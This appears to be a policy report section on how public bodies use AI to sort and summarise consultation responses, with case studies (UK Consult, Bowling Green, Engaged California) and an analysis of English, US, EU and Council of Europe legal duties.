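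It would help if the council fixed the auditor's fee and term in advance, let the auditor publish without permission, and gave opposition councillors a say in the appointment. For the panel, it could also follow the Council of Europe's rule on recruiting participants and have an independent body run the lottery.

Cost is the hardest objection for a small town to answer. Paying 15 panel members £150 each per meeting, for four meetings a year, would cost £9,000 before childcare, translation and a facilitator. By comparison, *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* estimates computing costs of about $8 for 500 participants.

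Mushkani proposes scaling the safeguards to the system's impact, in four tiers. Internal analysis needs only documentation and occasional review. But the third tier, which includes any system whose output represents something to the public, requires full checkpoints, readiness for an independent audit and an enforceable right to redress. A mediator that publishes "the residents' view" would probably belong there, so the tiers may do little to reduce a small town's obligations.

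One advantage of small towns is that a single person can read everything residents write. If 200 residents write 65 words each, the average in the Habermas Machine experiments, their contributions total 13,000 words, which take about an hour to read. A town could hire an outside reader for a day to compare these contributions with the drafts and the final statement. Several towns could share an auditor for the technical checks, and perhaps a panel to review the mediator they all use.

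The reader should be able to hold up publication, but that power is of little use if the council can't finish the consultation another way. Chwalisz and colleagues argue that people who have kept up their own deliberation skills can carry on when the technology fails. The same applies when an overseer switches it off. The council should know before the consultation opens who would write the statement without the AI mediator.

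## What public bodies have done and what the law requires

Public bodies have so far used AI mostly to sort and summarise what people tell them, not to write statements on the public's behalf. Some of the best-documented cases are Consult (a tool for UK government consultations), a 2025 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the Engaged California programme. Each raises the same questions about who set the terms, what humans checked, what happened to the result and whether anyone could object to it.

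### Consult in the United Kingdom

The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team inside the UK government, built Consult to sort written answers to government consultations into themes. A language model reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit. The model then assigns each answer to one or more themes, and policymakers can see how often each theme appears.

The first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, which closed in February 2025. The government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures* counts responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations. The government wrote the questions and a background paper. Four of its staff revised the themes, for example by splitting a theme about legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each characteristic.

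*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six reviewers checked the themes Consult had assigned to responses and changed nothing in 60% of the responses. The average F1 score, which is lowered by both missed themes and wrongly added ones, was 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match. If a reviewer finds themes A, B and C in a response and Consult finds only A and B, the score is 0.8.

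In an earlier test, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other, so Consult seems to agree with reviewers almost as much as they agree with each other. But the Scottish reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. Röttger and colleagues found that people often leave plausible AI text unchanged, so reviewers who started from a blank form might have agreed with Consult less. The tool's official record, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in May 2025, describes a separate comparison with a senior adviser's choices. Consult matched the adviser's themes 62% of the time, compared with 70% to 73% for two human labellers. The humans also skipped responses or made similar slips in 29 of 1,200 cases, while Consult made no such slips. i.AI ran all these tests on its own tool.

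Consult was worst at identifying arguments that were missing from the list of themes. It used the label "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". An official relying on the uncorrected labels would have thought these people had offered no argument.

The software caused only part of the problem. Reviewers sometimes chose "Other" by mistake, or to mark a response as negative. They later realised that most of the missing arguments had been in Consult's longer first list but not in the final one.

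Makinson and colleagues play down such errors because the errors hardly changed the ranking of themes, which they call the key driver of policy recommendations. On one question, the two most common themes swapped places and no theme moved more than one place. On two others, one theme moved five places. A ranking is useful to a minister who wants to know the most common worries, but much less useful for finding a legal or medical problem that only three people noticed.

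The Scottish Government published its analysis with revised proposals, along with individual responses from people who had agreed to publication. The UK government said the consultation would inform a bill. i.AI published its code and evaluation, so anyone can inspect the method. According to DSIT's record, Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions. Complaints go to the department that ran the consultation, but people whose argument ended up under "No Reason Given" would probably never find out that it had.

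In September 2026, the Incubator for AI (i.AI) was still testing Consult on a few live consultations and planned a wider release in 2027, according to its *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. It is unclear how much people will check by then. The Scottish reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response but still said they would rather not check them all. The government has promised that officials will always review the themes and the sorting, but they could do that on a dashboard without reading every response.

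The Department for Transport has a separate tool. Computer Weekly reports that it uses several language models and assigns a theme only if a majority agree, which should remove some random errors.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Warren County, which includes Bowling Green, expects rapid growth and wanted a plan for the next 25 years. PBS reports that Jigsaw, a technology unit at Google, approached the county's elected leader, Doug Gorman, with a new AI tool called Sensemaker. The county worked with Jigsaw and a local firm to run a consultation, which asked residents an open question about what they wanted to see in their community over those 25 years.

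Residents of Bowling Green posted ideas on Polis and voted on one another's. According to Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI*, 7,890 people gave 1,034,868 responses to 3,940 ideas in 33 days. AI was used only after the voting, when Sensemaker, which runs on Google's Gemini, grouped the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, measured agreement and drafted a report.

A million responses works out at about 131 per person and 263 per idea, so the average idea got a response from only about 3% of the participants. The software chose which ideas to show them. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* that redeveloping the riverfront had over 80% support. That figure describes only the volunteers who voted on the riverfront ideas. It may well be close to what the whole county thinks, but a volunteer sample cannot establish this.

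The WKU Herald, a student newspaper, reported that the site had received over 5,000 statements by 5 March, with nearly two weeks left. The final count was lower, at 3,940, presumably because moderators removed some statements and merged or rejected duplicates. A public list of the removals, with reasons, would let residents check this.

The published report has a notice that AI categorised the ideas and wrote the summary. Neither the county nor Jigsaw appears to have published an accuracy test for this consultation like the one i.AI ran in Scotland. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports an average of 28 days of work saved and a survey in which 83% of residents expected the report to lead to a better plan. Both figures come from the supplier, and the second measures only residents' optimism about the plan.

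The consultation did become part of the county's planning. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (April 2026) describes it as one stage in an effort to identify priorities and recommend projects. Residents could vote against any idea they saw, but doing so would not correct a misleading summary of it. There seems to have been no formal way to challenge the summary, although anyone can compare it with the published ideas.

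### Engaged California

California's Office of Data and Innovation runs Engaged California. A 2025 pilot asked people in Los Angeles about recovery from that year's fires. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, assessed the pilot and found substantive strengths and some areas for refinement. The second round, which asked state employees how to make government more efficient, has the most useful record of the AI's mistakes.

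Over ten weeks, 1,469 California state employees, about 0.6% of the state's workforce, left 2,477 comments. The Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* explains that the team had planned to rank the most popular solutions. It instructed a language model to extract each problem and solution so that it could count them. This didn't work because the comments were too long and varied, and many contained several ideas along with context and feelings. The team instead sorted the comments into 10 themes and 65 subthemes.

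The team deserves credit for that decision. A model would have produced a top ten if they had insisted, and readers could not have known that the counts meant little.

Researchers sorted a random sample by hand to create the categories, and the AI applied them to the rest. Data engineers compared the AI's labels with the researchers' and looked for outliers. They found that when the model could not categorise a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes. They made the definitions more specific and labelled the remaining difficult comments by hand. The team also keeps every version of its prompts, so an auditor could see which instructions produced which labels. The team's account of the work does not include an error rate, so the result is hard to compare with Consult's.

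The state published the labelled comments for readers to explore, and Government Technology reports that the state has released raw data for independent analysis. Publishing this material gives outsiders a real chance to find mistakes, but it doesn't oblige the state to correct them.

The third round, in 2026, was the first open to all Californians. The state chose the subject, how AI affects work. A questionnaire ran from 7 May to 2 July. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026) promised live discussions with a smaller group that reflected the workforce, followed by a report. Over 2,700 people, in a state of about 39 million, had taken part by the time Engaged California published *What we heard*. Bowling Green attracted nearly three times as many from a far smaller population.

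The Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you on AI* reports that an executive order directs state departments to incorporate the consultation's findings "to the extent practicable". This is a stronger commitment than most consultations get, but a department can ignore a finding and say that adopting it was not practicable. The order would be easier to enforce politically if departments had to publish their reasons for not adopting findings.

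### When English officials read only a summary

English courts judge consultations by four rules, the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case against the London Borough of Brent. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage. It must give people enough information to respond intelligently and enough time to do so. It must also conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides. The Consultation Institute, a British body that advises on consultations, notes that the Supreme Court confirmed these principles in the 2014 Moseley case.

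The principles also cover what a public body tells the people it consults. In Moseley, the London Borough of Haringey had asked residents about a cut in support for council tax bills without mentioning the alternatives, such as raising the tax or using reserves. The Supreme Court found this unfair. A court might take a similar view of the loaded question about the town-centre charge. A public body can make this mistake without using AI, and even a perfectly accurate AI mediator would not correct it.

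The fourth principle matters most if councillors read only an AI summary. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, argues from general principles rather than a ruling about AI that decision-makers do not have to read every one of thousands of responses. If they rely on an AI summary, the firm says, it must be fair and give enough prominence to the most important points.

In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers may rely on a briefing from their officials. But it did not treat a minister as knowing everything the officials knew, so a decision can be unlawful if the briefing leaves out something so important that the minister had to consider it. By analogy, councillors could rely on an AI summary until someone shows that it omitted such a point.

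One weakness in the analogy is that an official who writes a briefing can usually answer a minister's questions about the responses, because the official or a colleague has read them. If a model sorts the responses and writes the summary, perhaps nobody in the council has read an important one. A claimant could argue that the council cannot conscientiously consider a response that no person has seen. The council could reply that the principle concerns whether the argument reached the decision-maker, and that tired officials also miss arguments. DSIT acknowledges the problem in its record of Consult, which lists legal concerns about the need for "all responses to be appropriately read and considered".

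Under either argument, Consult's "Other" labels are a bigger legal risk than its F1 score. An argument that appears in one of 2,000 responses has almost no effect on the score, but a court may think the minister should have seen it. Officials could reduce the risk by reading every response that the software cannot place, every response from organisations and experts, and a sample of the rest.

In the town-centre case, councillors who had read only the published statement would be open to legal challenge, because the statement left out the objections. A court would probably care much less about whether a person or a model wrote it.

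Deleting copied responses, like those from the shopkeepers' trade association, also carries a legal risk. The Consultation Institute's *Gunning* warns that deleting 500 identical emails could breach the fourth principle, and advises public bodies to write down beforehand how they will handle duplicates. Software that removes duplicates before analysing the responses could therefore create the same risk, unless it records how many there were.

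Under their equality duty, public bodies in Great Britain must also have due regard to how a decision affects people with characteristics such as disability, race or age. The Consultation Institute warns that an equality assessment might not satisfy this duty if AI helped to write it and nobody caught the errors. The same argument could apply to a consultation summary that leaves out wheelchair users.

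No English court appears to have decided whether a public body may rely on an AI summary of consultation responses, though a case may come. MLex's *UK tech minister could face challenge over AI use* (2026) reported in April that two campaigners planned to challenge a government consultation on children's online safety. One of their complaints, which a court could decide without ruling on AI summaries, was that respondents had to accept a privacy policy allowing companies such as Meta and Google to receive their data.

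Claimants usually enforce the Gunning principles through judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. They must normally apply promptly, and within three months. Even if they prove a mistake, the court generally has to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without it. A decision could therefore stand even if a resident showed that the software had left out an argument.

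### Comments on proposed US rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to publish most proposed rules and let the public comment. An agency must consider the relevant material it receives and explain the basis of the final rule. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that the agency must also respond to significant comments. Roughly, a comment is significant if it raises a point that, if correct, would cast doubt on the rule or require a change to it.

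A single good comment can therefore matter more than a million copies of a slogan. In 2024, the Supreme Court temporarily blocked a federal plan to limit air pollution that crosses state lines. The court thought the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to adequately answer commenters who asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out.

The number of comments, by contrast, proves little. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. An AI tool that sorts comments by argument would fit the law well, because it would help staff find and answer each distinct point. A mediator that merges comments into a statement most commenters could accept would be a poor fit, because it would remove objections that the agency has to answer.

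US law is as unsettled as English law on whether an agency may let AI do all the reading. A challenger would argue that the word "consider" in the Act requires a person's judgement. The agency could cite a 1936 Supreme Court case, which said that the official who decides must hear the evidence but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse it. It could also cite the Court's 1978 ruling that courts may not normally impose procedures that Congress did not require. Subordinates, however, are people whom the agency can question and discipline, and no court appears to have ruled on whether software can take their place.

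A challenger would also have trouble proving what happened. Courts usually judge an agency by its published reasons and the official record, and they rarely let anyone question officials about how they reached a decision. An agency's response to comments will show whether it missed a significant one, but the record may not show that a model wrote an answer and nobody considered it.

These duties apply to federal rules, so they did not cover Bowling Green's plan or California's discussions. Officials there mostly answer to voters for how they use the results.

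### When the EU's AI Act treats a mediator as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for systems it classes as high-risk. One category covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system falls into this category only if that is its intended purpose and people are directly exposed to its output.

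Whether a system falls into this category depends on the provider's intention, including how it advertises the system, and not on the system's actual effect. A persuasion tool is therefore covered even if it persuades no one, but a general recommendation system that changes political opinions by accident is not. Voting behaviour includes whether people vote at all. The category covers local elections and referendums, and it applies whether a party, a charity or a public body uses the system.

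Most AI mediators would fall outside this category because they are not meant to affect an election or referendum. Participants who rank draft statements or approve one are voting in the ordinary sense, but a consultation is neither an election nor a referendum. However, none of the examples the Commission gives for this category is a deliberation tool, so anyone applying the Commission's draft to a mediator has to argue by analogy.

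| Use of the system | Likely position under the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Residents agree a statement on parking, and the council then decides | Outside | No election or referendum |
| Software sorts consultation answers for officials | Outside | No electoral purpose, and the public does not see the output directly |
| A chatbot matches people's views with the closest party | Inside | The draft gives this as an example |
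| A campaign uses a chatbot to win people over before a referendum | Inside | The draft covers chatbots that political actors use to persuade voters |
| A citizens' assembly uses a mediator to write a recommendation, which the government sends to voters before a referendum | Unsettled | The parties could dispute both the purpose and the exposure |

The last case is realistic, since Ireland has held referendums after citizens' assemblies. A critic would say that a recommendation to vote yes is meant to affect votes, and that voters read the model's own words. The developer could reply that the mediator's purpose is to report what the assembly thinks. The draft also excludes software that writes campaign material for party staff to review and deliver, and the developer could argue that a text assembly members edit and approve should be excluded too. That argument is weaker if the members approve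 the model's text unchanged.

A neutral explanation of the referendum would be safer, because the draft excludes chatbots that give only factual information about elections. It also excludes general-purpose chatbots with sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the examples but wants the Commission to state more clearly which safeguards are enough. Meanwhile, a developer who builds a facilitator on a general-purpose chatbot could make it decline when a participant asks how to vote.

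Adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the category. An exemption covers some systems that do a narrow or preparatory task, or that improve work a person has already finished. The draft gives the example of software that checks the tone of campaign texts. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. EU data protection law defines profiling to include the automated evaluation of someone's personal preferences, and a mediator like the Habermas Machine predicts how each participant would rank the draft statements. If the opinions can be traced to identifiable people, this arguably counts as profiling. The exemption might then be harder to claim for a mediator used in a referendum than for a simple summarising tool, though no authority appears to have decided the point.

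A system classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act can still be used, but its provider must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The organisation using it has duties too. The documentation and logs would be valuable to an auditor. The Act does not specify what share of a group must support a statement, or how much space a minority's objection should get.

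The duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new date for systems in this category as 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Commission planned to adopt its final guidelines by the end of 2026, and they could treat borderline cases differently.

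### Disclosure duties that already apply in the EU

Other parts of the AI Act apply to AI mediators that have nothing to do with elections. The Act's transparency rules began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This requirement would cover most chat facilitators and the private side of caucus mediation. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking it.

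An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. A council in France or Poland that posted a mediator's unedited summary of residents' views would probably have to disclose this. But disclosure is not required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Any sensible council would have an official review the summary, so many residents may never learn that AI wrote it.

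The exception makes sense for a newspaper, where an editor answers for the article however the reporter drafted it. It makes less sense for a group statement, because the official who reviews the text is not one of the people whose views it presents. Participants in caucus mediation would normally know that AI was used, but readers of the statement might not.

None of this applies to a British council that uses a mediator only in Britain. Its duties come mainly from consultation, equality and data protection law.

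### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. States can either apply it directly to other companies or deal with those companies in another way.

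Under Article 5, states must take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. They must also seek to protect people's fair access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. Other articles provide for transparency, oversight, risk management and remedies for human rights violations.

Article 5 could plausibly cover a public AI mediator that consistently left out one group's views, or a facilitator that pushed people towards a particular policy. This reading is open to dispute because the treaty does not mention mediators. It also gives states wide freedom over how to comply, so a government could argue that its existing consultation law is enough. Article 5 requires measures that "seek to" protect democratic processes, so one bad consultation would not prove that a state had breached it.

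The treaty is not yet in force, as far as the latest official records show. It needs five ratifications, including three by member states of the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026, but the EU is not one of those member states. As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United Kingdom and the United States, but no other ratification.

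The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act. Ratification may therefore change little at first for a company that sells mediators in the EU. It could matter more in non-EU countries that ratify the treaty and have no AI law of their own.

### Who can enforce each duty

| Duty | Who bears it | Who can enforce it | Gap that remains for AI mediators |
|---|---|---|---|
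| Take consultation responses into account conscientiously (England) | The public body that consults | Anyone with a sufficient interest, through judicial review | **Argued:** no court appears to have decided how far officials may rely on an AI summary |
| Consider comments on a proposed rule and answer the significant ones (United States) | The federal agency | People whom the rule harms, in federal court | **Argued:** it is unclear whether AI can do the reading, and state and local consultations fall outside |
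| Meet the high-risk requirements for systems meant to influence votes (EU) | Mainly the provider, and also the organisation that uses the system | National market surveillance authorities, to which anyone can complain | **Argued** in borderline cases: most mediators seem to fall outside, and the duties start only in December 2027 |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI and disclose published AI text (EU) | The provider for chatbots, and the publisher for published text | The same national authorities, once each country has set them up | **In force:** human review and editorial responsibility remove the duty to disclose published text |
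| Protect fair access to public debate and the free formation of opinions (Council of Europe) | States that ratify the convention | Each state's own courts and oversight bodies, with reports to the other parties | **Argued, and not yet in force:** the text does not mention mediators, and individuals cannot take a case to an international court under it |
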